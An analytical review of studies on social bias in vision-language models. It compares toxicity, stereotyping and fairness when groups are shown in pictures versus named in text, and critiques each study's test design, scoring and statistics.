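GPT-4o's text completions were more negative and more toxic than Llama's in most cases, while its image descriptions were less often negative than LLaVA's in most dimensions. These rankings cannot show whether OpenAI did more to prevent harmful output for images than for text, because GPT-4o was compared with a different model in each task, and Llama may simply have been milder than LLaVA. Comparing GPT-4o's completions with its own descriptions is more useful. Only the completions were highly toxic, and a change of model cannot be the reason because GPT-4o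 wrote both.

The ranking on text is also in some doubt. The paper reports 105,560 associations for Llama in the singular template, which is exactly 260 completions for each of 406 descriptors, but only 44,085 for GPT-4o, and doesn't explain the shortfall. GPT-4o may have refused some requests, or the researchers may have run it fewer times or removed its repeated answers. If they removed repeats for one model and not the other, the percentages do not measure the same thing. A model that gives one harmless answer nine times and an insult once is 10% toxic if every answer counts, but 50% toxic if each distinct answer counts once.

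Although the image descriptions had low toxicity, GPT-4o rated most of their associations as slightly to highly biased on a scale of 1 to 5, and gave some subjective descriptions the top rating. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) lists *BiasDora* among studies that rely on sentiment analysis, and objects that positive sentences can carry stereotypes too. The criticism is fair for the sentiment results, which Raj and colleagues deliberately focused on negative associations. It applies less to the study as a whole, which also used GPT-4o's ratings.

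### Effects of the test design

Some of the gap in toxicity must come from the scoring, because the classifier received the descriptor along with the model's word in the text task but received no descriptor in the image task. Several of the printed toxic completions, such as GPT-4o's "kidnapper" for "Italian" and Llama's "worm" for "skinny person", would probably score lower as single words.

Other completions, such as "ugly", "pervert" and "trash", might well score high even alone. The published percentages don't show how many toxic completions are of this kind, but this would be easy to check by running the same classifier on the completed words without their sentences. If toxicity then fell to the level of the image descriptions, scoring the words within their sentences would account for the whole difference.

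The forced letter also changes which words appear. When a model completes a sentence freely, the probability of a word w that begins with the letter l is

P(w) = P(l) × P(w | l)

where P(l) is the probability that the model picks a word starting with that letter, and P(w | l) is the probability of this particular word once the letter is settled. The test gives every letter the same weight, so the word's share of the completions becomes

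P_test(w) = (1/26) × P(w | l)

Suppose a model outside the test would begin one answer in a thousand with the letter k, and half of those answers would be "kidnapper". A user would then see "kidnapper" in 0.05% of completions. In the test, it makes up 1.9% of completions, nearly 40 times as much.

The forced letter can also hide bias. If a model would answer "burden" 60% of the time without it, the test can record that answer in at most one completion out of 26, or 3.8%, because the other letters rule it out. The test therefore overstates how often a model gives rare insults and understates how often it gives its most frequent one. It is unknown whether the letter raised or lowered toxicity overall, which a second run without it would have shown. Raj and colleagues remark that models otherwise return likely biased words, which suggests that free completions would not have been harmless.

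A few of the study's odder findings seem to result from the letter GPT-4o was given. It gave "xenophobic" and "zealous" for many different descriptors, which Raj and colleagues attribute partly to a limited vocabulary. English has very few common words starting with x that describe a person. If GPT-4o answered "xenophobic" every time it got that letter, 3.8% of its completions would be negative for every group, whatever it had learned about them. There are also few verbs starting with u, which may help explain why GPT-4o's toxic associations include "white person" with "urinating".

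The researchers also report that models compare people with animals, for example "Indian" with "zebra", "heavy person" with "ox" and "African" with "ostrich". A model has few nouns to choose from when the word must begin with z or o, so these pairs are weak evidence of a learned prejudice unless the same animals appear much less often for other groups. The tf-idf score should have lowered the ranking of words that a model gave to every group, but it is less effective against a word spread over a few dozen descriptors. The required letter is a poor explanation for Llama's link between "African" and "gorilla", because many ordinary nouns for people begin with g, such as "guest" and "guard".

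The sentiment classifier also adds some noise. It was a small neural network trained on sentences from film reviews, and it labelled every completion positive or negative, even a neutral one such as "tenant". Some of the negative associations in every dimension may therefore be neutral words, which makes it hard to judge how bad a figure of 20% is.

At least one difference between the tasks worked against the image descriptions. One of the four image instructions asked for stereotypes outright, while the text task asked only for a word. A model that names a common prejudice in response is following the instruction, so its answer doesn't show what it would write about the same picture unprompted. This instruction should have made the image descriptions more negative, so their low toxicity is some evidence of a real difference. However, stereotypes like "lazy" or "unhealthy" are not rude enough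 for most toxicity classifiers to flag.

The pictures themselves may have lowered the scores, because a person's appearance may not show that they are Italian or an atheist. Raj and colleagues assigned every word to the descriptor used to produce the picture, and they do not report whether GPT-4o and LLaVA recognised the group. For dimensions that are hard to see, a low score may mean only that the model did not recognise the group.

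Given these problems, the study supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. In 2024, GPT-4o produced offensive words about named groups when it had to supply a word with a given first letter, and it rarely used words that were offensive in isolation when it wrote about generated pictures. The study does not establish that a picture made GPT-4o's language about the same person less offensive.

### Where image descriptions scored worse

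In *BiasDora*, Raj and colleagues report that word completions are clearly more toxic than image descriptions. They do not rank the two tasks by overall sentiment, and their paper offers little support for the idea that image descriptions are more negative. Neither the July 2024 version nor the paper published that November makes that claim.

The 16% for gender in LLaVA's descriptions is the only percentage in the paper's text that shows more toxicity in image descriptions than in word completions. Gender toxicity was minimal in both language models' completions. It was not a problem in GPT-4o's descriptions either, so the cause appears to be LLaVA or the Stable Diffusion pictures rather than image description in general. The figure may also rest on few words, because the paper does not specify which instruction produced it. Under the lexical instruction, LLaVA had only 581 associations left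 across all nine dimensions. If they were spread evenly, each dimension had about 65, and 16% would be about ten words. Under the subjective instruction it had 9,978, and 16% would be nearly 180 words per dimension.

GPT-4o's ratings contradict the toxicity score here, since they showed minimal gender bias in the same model's descriptions. (The paper prints "LLAMA" in this passage, but Llama described no pictures, so LLaVA must be meant.)

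In one case, involving GPT-4o, the same model seems to have done worse with pictures than with words. Most gender associations in its word completions were rated slightly biased or not biased, but Raj and colleagues report significant biases in gender and sexual orientation among its first associations with pictures. They do not test the difference, and they also write that GPT-4o had few highly biased associations in its image descriptions, so this evidence is tentative and deserves a proper test.

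GPT-4o had 19,379 significant associations in the image task and 5,230 in the text task. This difference isn't evidence that its image descriptions are more biased than its text completions, because the lists include positive and neutral words, and a description of up to 200 tokens contains far more words than a one-word completion. The paper also reports that biases about sexuality and gender are more pronounced in "image generations", which are the pictures generated by DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, not descriptions of them. The July version made this easier to misread because a caption named GPT-4o as the generator. Raj and colleagues corrected it to DALL-E 3 in the published paper.

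### An earlier test with the same task

A year before *BiasDora*, a smaller study used fill-in-the-blank sentences with pictures and got the opposite result. *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models* (Ruggeri and Nozza, 2023) tested ViLT and VisualBERT, two early models that predict a missing word but do not write longer text. Each sentence had a neutral subject, as in "Somebody dreams of being a ...", and was paired with a photograph of a face that showed the person's gender, ethnicity and age. The study used 2,500 pairs, 50 for each combination of two genders, five ethnic categories and five age ranges.

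For each pair, the researchers looked up the model's ten most likely words in HurtLex, a list of offensive, aggressive and hateful words. They compared the results with an earlier test of text-only models, in which the sentences referred to the person with words such as "the woman". VisualBERT contains BERT, one of the language models from that test. The share of hurtful words was 2.67% for BERT, 3.24% for VisualBERT and 4.86% for ViLT.

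Ruggeri and Nozza conclude that showing social groups as images leads to more hurtful completions than naming them in text. Their scoring avoids the main weakness of *BiasDora* because it checks words against the same list for both kinds of input. But the effect is small, with VisualBERT producing about one more hurtful word in every 175 than BERT. They describe BERT's score as just over half of VisualBERT's, although by their published figures it is 82%.

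It is also doubtful that the faces caused the increase. Ruggeri and Nozza found that VisualBERT's suggestions changed little from one picture to the next, so the model was largely ignoring the pictures. The sentences had also changed, from "the woman" to "somebody", and VisualBERT had received further training on images and captions that BERT never had. Either change could account for half a percentage point. Testing VisualBERT on the original sentences, which named the group, without showing it faces would have shown how much of the increase occurred without pictures.

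## Free text written with and without a picture

Ruggeri and Nozza concluded that models complete sentences with more hurtful words when they see a face than when they read a word such as "woman". Their comparison has another flaw, because the score they quote for BERT covers fewer words than the one for VisualBERT. It comes from Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), who introduced the sentence test in *HONEST*. They published scores for a model's one, five and 20 most likely words, but not for its ten most likely. The 2.67% that Ruggeri and Nozza compare with VisualBERT's top ten is BERT's score for its top five. With equal numbers of words, the result depends on how many the researcher counts:

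| Most likely words counted | BERT, group named | VisualBERT, face shown | ViLT, face shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.67% | 4.28% | 5.34% |
| 10 | not published | 3.24% | 4.86% |
| 20 | 3.55% | 2.70% | 4.51% |

VisualBERT looks worse than BERT over the top five words and better over the top 20. The top five matter more in practice because a model is more likely to produce them, but a finding that reverses with the cutoff is weak. The comparison also depends on which language model is the baseline. RoBERTa-base, a text-only model that Nozza and colleagues tested, scored 5.38% over five words and 5.74% over 20, higher than either model that was given faces.

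The people in the two tests also differed. The text-only test referred to people with 28 English terms such as "woman" and "boys", half male and half female, and never mentioned ethnicity, which the faces showed. This early work is therefore poor evidence that faces make completions more hurtful. It also had models produce only single words, whereas later studies had them write keywords or whole stories.

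### Sets of nearly identical people

Howard and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They used the matched sets of images described earlier, which they generated with Stable Diffusion using a technique that keeps most of the image fixed while the description of the person changes. Real photographs of two surgeons of different races also differ in lighting, clothes and background, any of which could change what a model writes.

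Most of the sets (7,936) cover two genders and six racial groups. Another 5,052 combine gender with five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed), and 836 combine those characteristics with race. Each of five open models responded three times to each picture and instruction. The five main instructions produced 12.8 million responses. The rest of the 57 million responses came from further instructions, attempts to reduce bias, and requests to rate people with a number.

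Some scholars object to this kind of experiment. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has argued that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same, because race shapes a person's whole life. Howard and colleagues agree, but reply that they are changing a picture, not a person. That seems a fair answer when the question is how someone's appearance affects a model's output.

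Stable Diffusion may itself draw some groups in a stereotyped way, so the models could be reacting partly to those stereotypes. To check, Howard and colleagues gave the models 4,934 real photographs. They had no matched sets of photographs, so they could not repeat the main calculation, but the same model again produced the most toxic output. The generated pictures are therefore unlikely to be the only source of the problem.

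### Each model against its own language model

Howard and colleagues also tested how much of the bias was already in the language model that each vision-language model was built from. They replaced the picture with a sentence that began "You are looking at a picture of a" and gave the person's traits and occupation, for example "obese" and "mechanic". They then asked the language model for five keywords for the person's characteristics, as they had asked the vision-language model when it was shown the picture. Each language model gave about half a million responses, as many as its counterpart.

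For each set, the researchers calculated MaxToxicity, the gap between the highest and lowest toxicity scores. The table shows the vision-language model's result minus the language model's, so a positive number means the gap was wider with pictures. "90%" is the 90th percentile.

| Model | Average, race and gender | Average, physique and race | Average, physique and gender | 90%, race and gender | 90%, physique and race | 90%, physique and gender |
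|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Three of the five models had wider gaps with pictures in every column. InstructBLIP hardly changed, and LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model, mostly had narrower gaps. Across all models and kinds of sets, the averages rose by only 0.02 and the 90th percentiles by 0.05. The biggest increase was in LLaVA-13b, whose 90th percentile for physique and gender went from 0.23 to 0.39. Pictures therefore made a difference mainly in the minority of sets that already had large gaps.

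Howard and colleagues apparently compared InstructBLIP and LLaVA-7b with the same language model, because subtracting the changes in the table from each model's published scores gives the same six values. The gaps widened noticeably in LLaVA-7b but barely changed in InstructBLIP. So whether pictures bring out more bias from a given language model seems to depend on how the developers added vision.

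MaxToxicity measures disparity, so Howard and colleagues' table doesn't show that training a vision-language model generally increases toxicity, as they write. Suppose a language model's keywords score 0.30 for a thin man and 0.40 for an obese man. The average is 0.35 and the gap is 0.10. With pictures, the scores fall to 0.05 and 0.35, so the average drops to 0.20 but the gap triples to 0.30. The model would be less toxic for both men, but the table would show a large increase. Average scores for both versions of the model would show whether the text became more toxic as well as more unequal.

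### How good the match is

The text and picture versions differ in several ways that could affect the gap. Only the words for the person's traits change within a text set, while pictures in a set also differ in small details of the face, clothes or background, however well the generator controls them. Like random sampling, this extra variation tends to increase MaxToxicity even if it is unrelated to race or weight.

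Other differences should instead make the text version more sensitive to the group. The sentence states that the person is obese, whereas a model given a picture has to detect it. The sentence also contains little besides the trait and the job, so the language model has little else to write about. This makes the wider gaps with pictures more striking.

The two versions also came from models with different parameters, so some of the increase might appear even if the vision-language model received the written sentence instead of the picture. Howard and colleagues did not test this.

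Finally, the researchers made a text version only of the instruction that asked for five keywords, which are barely free text. Longer responses can differ in ways that a list of keywords cannot. When LLaVA-7b was asked to invent a backstory for the person in the picture, it wrote three times as much on average about White women as about Indian women. A toxicity score would not reflect that difference, and nobody knows whether the language model would have done the same from a written description.

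### What the correlations add

Howard and colleagues also checked whether the vision-language models and their language models had similar patterns of disparity. The correlation ranged from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-7b, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations probably compare the 52 combinations of traits in the picture sets, such as "obese man" or "old Indian person", and not the thousands of individual sets, because the reported p-values are consistent with about 50 data points.

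The researchers suggest that reducing bias in a language model before adding vision could make the finished model less biased. The correlations give some support for this. Squaring them gives the share of variation the two models have in common, 25% for LLaVA-Gemma and 59% for LLaVA-7b, so the language model's results leave a good deal of the variation unpredicted.

Some of the apparent bias shared by both kinds of text may be scoring error rather than prejudice inherited from the language model. Perspective scored both, so if it rates descriptive words such as "overweight" as toxic, that error would look the same as a bias that both models share.

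The correlation can also be high even if the gaps change greatly in size. If every gap doubled when pictures replaced words, the correlation would still be 1. LLaVA-7b can therefore have both the highest correlation with its language model and wider gaps in every column of the table.

### Stories for a user who attaches a photograph

In the experiments so far, the model writes about the person in the picture. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, the user instead attaches a photograph of their own face and asks for a short story about an imaginary person. The story must mention the character's job, education, field of study, family situation and personality, among other things. Since the user's face is irrelevant to the request, a model without gender bias should give characters the same range of jobs whether the user looks male or female.

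The researchers used 500 photographs for each gender, mostly close-ups of faces with little background. A separate language model then read each story and listed the character's attributes. The score for an attribute e, such as "nurse", is based on a statistic called total variation distance. For two genders it simplifies to

S(e) = 100 × |m − f| / (m + f)

where m and f are the numbers of stories with that attribute written for male and female users. If 10 stories for men and 30 for women have a nurse as the main character, "nurse" scores 50. The researchers average the scores within each category, such as jobs or personality traits, and then average the categories.

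The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.31 for jobs, 35.03 for fields of study, 27.02 for education, 20.07 for personality and 11.16 for family situation. The average is the 27.32 given earlier, compared with 21.43 for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, for which a written greeting indicated the user's gender.

The researchers think the difference of about six points may come from the less open cue in a photograph or from the extra training on images. One of their observations fits the first explanation. When users state their identity in words, some commercial models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often begin with a disclaimer that the identity makes no difference to the answer. The researchers saw no such disclaimers with photographs. An open statement may therefore make some models more cautious, though this doesn't show that it had the same effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

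The second explanation is hard to assess because the two Qwen models have different parameters. Switching models, even closely related ones, can easily change the score by six points when the user reveals their gender in the same way. With the same kind of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 35.11, almost eight points more than the 7B version, and the older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 37.83. Scores across all 20 vision-language models in the study ranged from 14.33 to 48.03.

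### Rare jobs and the bias score

The story score has a further problem, which is that a model with no bias at all would not score zero. If only one story in the whole experiment has a beekeeper in it, that story was written either for a man or for a woman, and "beekeeper" scores 100 in both cases. Chance has less influence on common attributes, but it never disappears:

| Stories with the attribute | Expected score with no bias |
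|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 8 |

The published formula gives every attribute the same weight, however rare it is. A model that generates many unusual jobs will therefore score higher than one that repeatedly generates "teacher" and "engineer", even if both treat men and women alike.

Differences in how varied the inputs were could affect the comparison between photographs and words. The vision-language model received hundreds of different faces, while the greeting in the text version conveyed little more than the user's gender. More varied input may well produce more varied stories, and so more rare attributes and a higher score. The researchers could check this by shuffling the gender labels at random and recalculating the score. The shuffled score would be due to chance, and they could subtract it from each model's original score.

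The score also does not measure how negative a story is, so the experiment is evidence about stereotypes in free text but not about negativity or toxicity.

### A blank picture is still a picture

A model might write differently after receiving a picture because of what the picture shows, or just because the input includes a picture. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, used stories about a man and a woman who know each other, for example as a couple, bandmates, a buyer and a seller, or a manager and an employee. They wrote 1,440 requests, each with a computer-generated picture of the situation. Each request gives the characters' names, their relationship and what happens to them. Where the roles are unequal, the request names both roles, such as manager and employee, but the model has to decide which character has which role.

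A revised version of the study, from October 2026, compares stories written with the full picture, with no picture and with a blank picture. The blank one might seem to be just another way of removing the picture, but the model processes it quite differently. In the notation used earlier for the whole chain, the three inputs are

- full picture: [P(E(x)); emb(q)]
- blank picture: [P(E(x₀)); emb(q)]
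- no picture: [emb(q)]

Here x is the full picture, x₀ is the blank one, and q is the written request. The encoder and connector turn the blank picture into vectors, just as they do any other picture. These vectors contain no information about the characters, but they aren't zero, and every word the model writes can depend on them.

Training increases the difference between giving a model a blank picture and giving it no picture. A vision-language model is trained on many examples in which the text after a picture refers to what the picture shows, but probably on few in which a request for a story follows a blank picture. A blank picture is therefore an unusual input that may itself change the model's behaviour, while a request without a picture looks like ordinary text.

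Every model that Xu and Wang tested with the blank picture gave the higher social status to the male character more often than to the female one, but in their 2025 experiments with full pictures, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had favoured female characters. A blank picture shows nobody, so this bias towards men cannot come from anyone's appearance. Because of this bias, a researcher who used a blank picture as the text-only baseline could underestimate the effect of a real picture or even get its direction wrong.

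The finding relies on a language model's judgment of which character in each story had higher status. In the 2025 version, three models acting as judges disagreed more about status than about most other measures. For the same stories by GPT-4o, the gender difference was about 2 percentage points according to one judge, 13 according to another and 25 according to the third. Results based on status therefore need stronger confirmation than results on which the judges agree.

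The experiment also can't show whether a face leads to more bias than a name, because the characters' names reveal their gender in all three versions and the picture only adds the scene. It can show whether adding a picture changes how a model treats a man and a woman already named in the text.

### Three changes at once

When researchers compare a vision-language model that sees a person with a language model that reads about one, they change three things. If V is the bias score of the vision-language model and L that of the language model, the total difference is

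V(picture) − L(words) = [V(words) − L(words)] + [V(words, blank) − V(words)] + [V(picture) − V(words, blank)]

The first bracket is the effect of the extra training, with the same words as input. The second is the effect of adding a picture that shows nothing. Only the third is the effect of showing the person instead of naming them. The brackets can have opposite signs, so the total might be close to zero even if training made a model more biased, because showing it a face could make it less biased.

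Howard and colleagues measured the total for keywords, and the experiment with the Qwen models measured it for stories. Both found more disparity with pictures in most of the models they compared, but the increases were modest, and two of the six pairs of models did not follow the pattern consistently. Xu and Wang's results with a blank picture suggest that the second bracket is not zero, at least for social status. None of the studies isolates the third bracket.

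The evidence on free text therefore supports only the claim that several vision-language models distinguish more between social groups when given a picture than related language models do when given words alone. Whether they also write more negatively or offensively about people overall is still unknown, because neither a gap in toxicity between groups nor a difference in fictional jobs measures that. An experiment could measure all three differences by giving one vision-language model the written description alone, the description with a blank picture, and the photograph without the description, and then giving the description to the original language model. Reporting average toxicity alongside the gaps would show, from the same responses, whether toxicity changes overall as well as between groups.

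## Choices and ratings with and without a picture

Some matched studies that use multiple-choice questions or ratings found more bias when a picture replaced a description, while others found that the picture made models treat groups more alike.

### Questions that the scenario cannot settle

Rezaei and colleagues took the situations in *Melange* from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). *BBQ* (2021) introduced this collection of more than 58,000 questions for testing language models. Each situation involves two people who differ in one characteristic. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting. One question is which of them was the secretary, and another is which was the board chair. The story doesn't give enough information to answer either question, so the only justified answer is "unknown".

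For the picture version, the researchers had an image generator draw the setting and the two people separately, then combined them. They paired people who looked alike in age, gender and race, apart from the characteristic under test. They dropped sexual orientation and nationality, which a picture rarely shows, and kept seven dimensions. This gave them 12,640 scenarios with ten pictures each, which they used in three settings:

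| Setting | What the model receives | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The story and the question | The man, the woman, "unknown" |
| Picture only | The picture and the question | Left, right, "unknown" |
| Picture with context | The picture, the question and a description of the scene that mentions neither person | Left, right, "unknown" |

The main score is the fairness ratio:

fairness ratio = number of "unknown" answers / number of all answers

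Suppose a model answers the question about the secretary for all ten pictures. It picks "unknown" five times, the woman four times and the man once. Its fairness ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. Four of the five answers that picked a person fit the stereotype that secretaries are women, so the stereotyped share is 0.8. For the question about the board chair, the stereotyped answer is the man. A calculation that ignores this reversal gave an average stereotyped share of 0.496 across all models and settings, about what random guessing between the man and the woman would give. The correct calculation gave 0.770.

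The average fairness ratio fell by 0.291, from 0.794 with text to 0.503 with pictures alone. The smallest drop was 0.098, in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the largest was 0.525, in InternVL3.5-38B, which answered "unknown" to 91% of the questions in text and 38% with pictures. A model with a low ratio in text can't drop as far, so the size of the drop can understate how much worse it did with pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B dropped by 0.336, not far above the average, but it started at 0.370, so it lost over 90% of its "unknown" answers, compared with 58% for InternVL3.5-38B.

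In the Qwen2.5-VL series, fairness fell less in larger models, by 0.345 at 3 billion parameters and 0.098 at 72 billion, but the InternVL3.5 series showed no such trend. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may have less capacity for connecting vision and language. They point to two Qwen3.6 models, where fairness fell by 0.414 in the mixture-of-experts version and 0.137 in the ordinary one. Their InternVL3.5 results contradict this, because the mixture-of-experts model had the smallest fall in that series, at 0.132.

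To check that models recognised the groups, the researchers asked seven of them questions such as which person looked wealthier, with no "unknown" option. The seven models answered 90.5 to 93.1% of these correctly, although their fairness ratios ranged from 0.080 to 0.898. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the lowest ratio but identified the right person 92.6% of the time. Counting only the pictures that a model had understood changed its fairness ratio by about 0.01 at most. (The ratios reported with this test are up to 0.085 higher than those in the main results, for reasons the paper does not explain, but this is too little to affect the conclusion.)

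So poor recognition is not the main cause, at least for those seven models, but they may have reacted to something else in the picture. Rezaei and colleagues did not control facial expressions or clothing colour, so a model might pick someone as the board chair because of a confident smile. That choice would still be unjustified, but it would not be a reaction to gender.

The picture-only setting also leaves out the story, which might have indicated that information was missing. Adding the neutral description raised the fairness ratio in 18 of the 23 models, and by 0.047 on average across all 23. That is about a sixth of the fall, so the missing story seems to be a minor cause. Rezaei and colleagues report that the models that lost the most with pictures recovered the most with the description. This is true of several InternVL3.5 models, such as the 14-billion-parameter version, which lost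 0.448 and recovered 0.157, but not of Qwen2-VL-7B, which lost 0.474 and recovered 0.002, or LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which recovered nothing.

When models did pick a person, the choice fit a stereotype more often in text (0.853) than with pictures alone (0.725). Multiplying these shares by the proportion of answers that picked someone gives a rough breakdown of 100 answers in each setting:

| Setting | "Unknown" | Fits a stereotype | Goes against it | Surplus of stereotyped answers |
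|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Picture only | 50 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Picture with context | 55 | 33 | 12 | 21 |

With pictures, the models picked a person about 29 more times in every 100. About 18 of those extra answers fit a stereotype and 11 went against one. The number of stereotyped answers doubled, but their surplus over answers that went against a stereotype grew only from 15 to 22. A good part of the lost fairness therefore comes from guessing that doesn't consistently favour either side. This breakdown is approximate because it combines averages across models and only some scenarios have stereotype labels.

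Abstention may explain why the stereotyped share was higher in text. If a model answers "unknown" to all but the most suggestive questions, most of its remaining answers will be stereotyped. In an extreme example from *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a model abstained on more than 90% of the questions in a text-only bias test, but roughly 94 to 96% of the answers it gave were stereotyped.

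### Choosing students and cooks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-MMBias*, compared how GPT-4o judged students from computer-generated pictures and from written descriptions. The students differed in race, gender, socio-economic status, health or hobbies. In one test, GPT-4o had to choose between two equally qualified students, for example for a recommendation. Leaving aside unreadable answers, which get less weight, the score is

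index = (B + 0.5 · R) / N

B is the number of times GPT-4o chose the student whom a biased judge would favour, R is the number of refusals, and N is the number of answers. An index of 0.5 means no preference. The severity of the bias is the distance from 0.5, whichever student benefits. This matters because the bias was not always against disadvantaged students, and many of the models in the wider study preferred poorer students.

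The other test imitates the implicit association test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair a group with a concept. GPT-4o labeled one student at a time, using choices such as "education-related" and "non-education-related", and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 in place of the reaction time.

Severity was higher with pictures than with text for all five characteristics in both tests. The published figures average 0.026 with text and 0.128 with pictures in the association test, and 0.029 and 0.113 in the choice between students. If GPT-4o never refused, the second pair of averages means that it chose one kind of student 53% of the time with text and 61% with pictures. The biases for three of the five characteristics were statistically significant with pictures, but none were with text.

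Refusals make the increase harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-4o refuses 80 out of 100 requests in text and chooses the favoured student in 16 of the other 20. The index is (16 + 40) / 100, or 0.56, and the severity is 0.06. With pictures, it refuses nothing and chooses the favoured student 60 times, so the severity rises to 0.10, even though the favoured student's share of the choices made falls from 80% to 60%. Severity alone therefore cannot distinguish a picture that made GPT-4o more prejudiced from one that only made it more willing to choose. In the association test, a picture could also change the confidence GPT-4o reports without changing its choices.

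*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same first author as *BiasDora*, tested Llama 3.2 with and without pictures. The pictures showed two people doing the same activity, such as cooking, and the model had to choose one of them for a role, such as cook. The answer options named the two groups, so the picture supplemented the labels rather than replacing them.

With pictures, Llama chose several European groups more often and several Asian groups less often. Raj and colleagues conclude that the visual part of the model is biased towards Europeans and against Asians. The shift alone does not establish this, because choosing one person always means rejecting the other. If Llama chose the Asian candidate 60% of the time without pictures and 50% with them, it would choose Asian candidates less often but treat both groups equally. The *VIGNETTE* comparison is good evidence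 that a picture can change whom a model chooses, even when the groups are already named, but it does not measure whether the choices became more biased overall.

### Ratings of politeness and offensiveness

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, got the opposite result to *Melange*. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which include vision-language models.) Kamruzzaman and Kim asked four open models how polite another person would find a remark, with five possible answers from "not polite at all" to "very polite". The text version described the person in words, such as "a White man", and the picture version used a photograph. A second task asked about offensiveness in the same way. Neither task had an option for "cannot tell".

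Kamruzzaman and Kim used photographs of 300 real people with neutral expressions. A third of the people described themselves as Asian, a third as Black and a third as White, and half of each group were women. Each task had 1,500 remarks, chosen so that each of the five ratings was equally common among the human labels. Every model rated every remark for every face, for a total of 3.6 million ratings. To get the same number of ratings from the text version, they repeated each of the six race and gender labels, such as "Black woman", 50 times. They also tried two other wordings of each prompt and shuffled the answer options.

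When words named the race, Gemma 3 predicted "not polite at all" unusually often for Black people, especially Black men, and "very offensive" far more often for Black people than for others. The gaps between groups were generally smaller with faces but did not disappear. One gap reversed, with Gemma predicting "barely polite" more often for men when words stated the gender but more often for women when a face showed it.

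Errors in recognising race explain little of the difference. When asked to identify a person's race, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL were right at least 93% of the time for each of the three groups. LLaVA and Llama 3.2 recognised only 79% and 76% of the Black faces, so these errors may have narrowed their gaps somewhat. Kamruzzaman and Kim left Latin people out of the main comparison because no model identified them more than 32% of the time.

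The size of the difference between words and faces is less certain. The study supports it with chi-square tests, which check whether counts differ more than they would by chance. But for the same rating and model, its printed examples compare Asian with Black people when the cue is words, and White with Asian people when the cue is faces. Each race also had 150,000 ratings for each model, task and type of cue, enough to make even a trivial gap statistically significant. Repeating the same label 50 times adds to that count but provides little new information.

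People from different groups may rate the same remark differently, so a gap in this experiment is not necessarily a mistake. Kamruzzaman and Kim checked this by comparing the models' answers with ratings from people of the stated race and gender. Giving the models this information about the rater rarely brought their answers closer to the human ratings, and sometimes made them worse. The gaps are therefore more likely to reflect stereotypes than real differences between groups.

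Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice some people to save others. In text, the models valued different groups of people differently, but here too they treated the groups much more alike with pictures. Yang and colleagues consider this a failure, although a researcher looking for bias might call it an improvement.

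Their other results suggest that the models were reacting less to the details. In text, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had a 10% probability of acting when this would sacrifice ten lives for each one saved, and 60% when it would save ten for each one lost. With pictures, the probability stayed between 30 and 35% regardless of the numbers. When Yang and colleagues had the models describe each picture and then decide from their own description, most responded to the numbers almost as they had in text, so the extra detail in the pictures was not the cause.

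A model that responds less to everything will also respond less to race, and this may have happened with the politeness ratings too. The recognition test shows that the models could identify a person's race when asked, but not that they used this information when they rated a remark.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task | Possible answers | Effect of pictures |
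|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Say which of two people a question is about | Either person or "unknown" | Fewer "unknown" answers |
| Li and colleagues | Label a student or choose between two | Two options, with refusals to choose a student counted as neutral | Stronger preferences |
| Raj and colleagues (*VIGNETTE*) | Choose one of two people for a role | Either person | Different groups favoured |
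| Kamruzzaman and Kim | Predict another person's rating | Five ratings | Smaller gaps |
| Yang and colleagues | Decide what to do in a moral dilemma | To act or not | Smaller differences between groups |

Comparing two people brings out more bias than judging one. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text alone, asking 19 language models questions such as whether a school should hire Mary, or whether it should hire Mary or James. For gender, answers about one person mostly differed little between groups, while comparisons led to clear preferences. This helps to explain why tests like *Melange* find a lot of bias. However, each of the studies that disagree about pictures used the same kind of task with and without them, so the type of task can explain their disagreement only if it affects words and pictures unequally.

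When models can abstain, a high share of "unknown" answers in text can hide a considerable preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the comparisons with and without the answer "prefer not to answer". On BBQ's gender questions, ten of the models they tested chose it between 80.5 and 99.7% of the time. Without it, stereotyped answers outnumbered the opposite ones by 6 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Rezaei and colleagues also tested, abstained 95% of the time when it could, but favored stereotyped answers by 34 points when it had to choose.

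If abstention hides more bias with text than with pictures, models will look fairer with text on tests that offer "unknown" as an answer, and may look fairer with pictures on tests that don't. This would fit both *Melange* and the politeness study, and could fit *Edu-MMBias* if GPT-4o refused more often in text. Abstention's effect has been measured only for text, so the rest of the explanation is conjecture.

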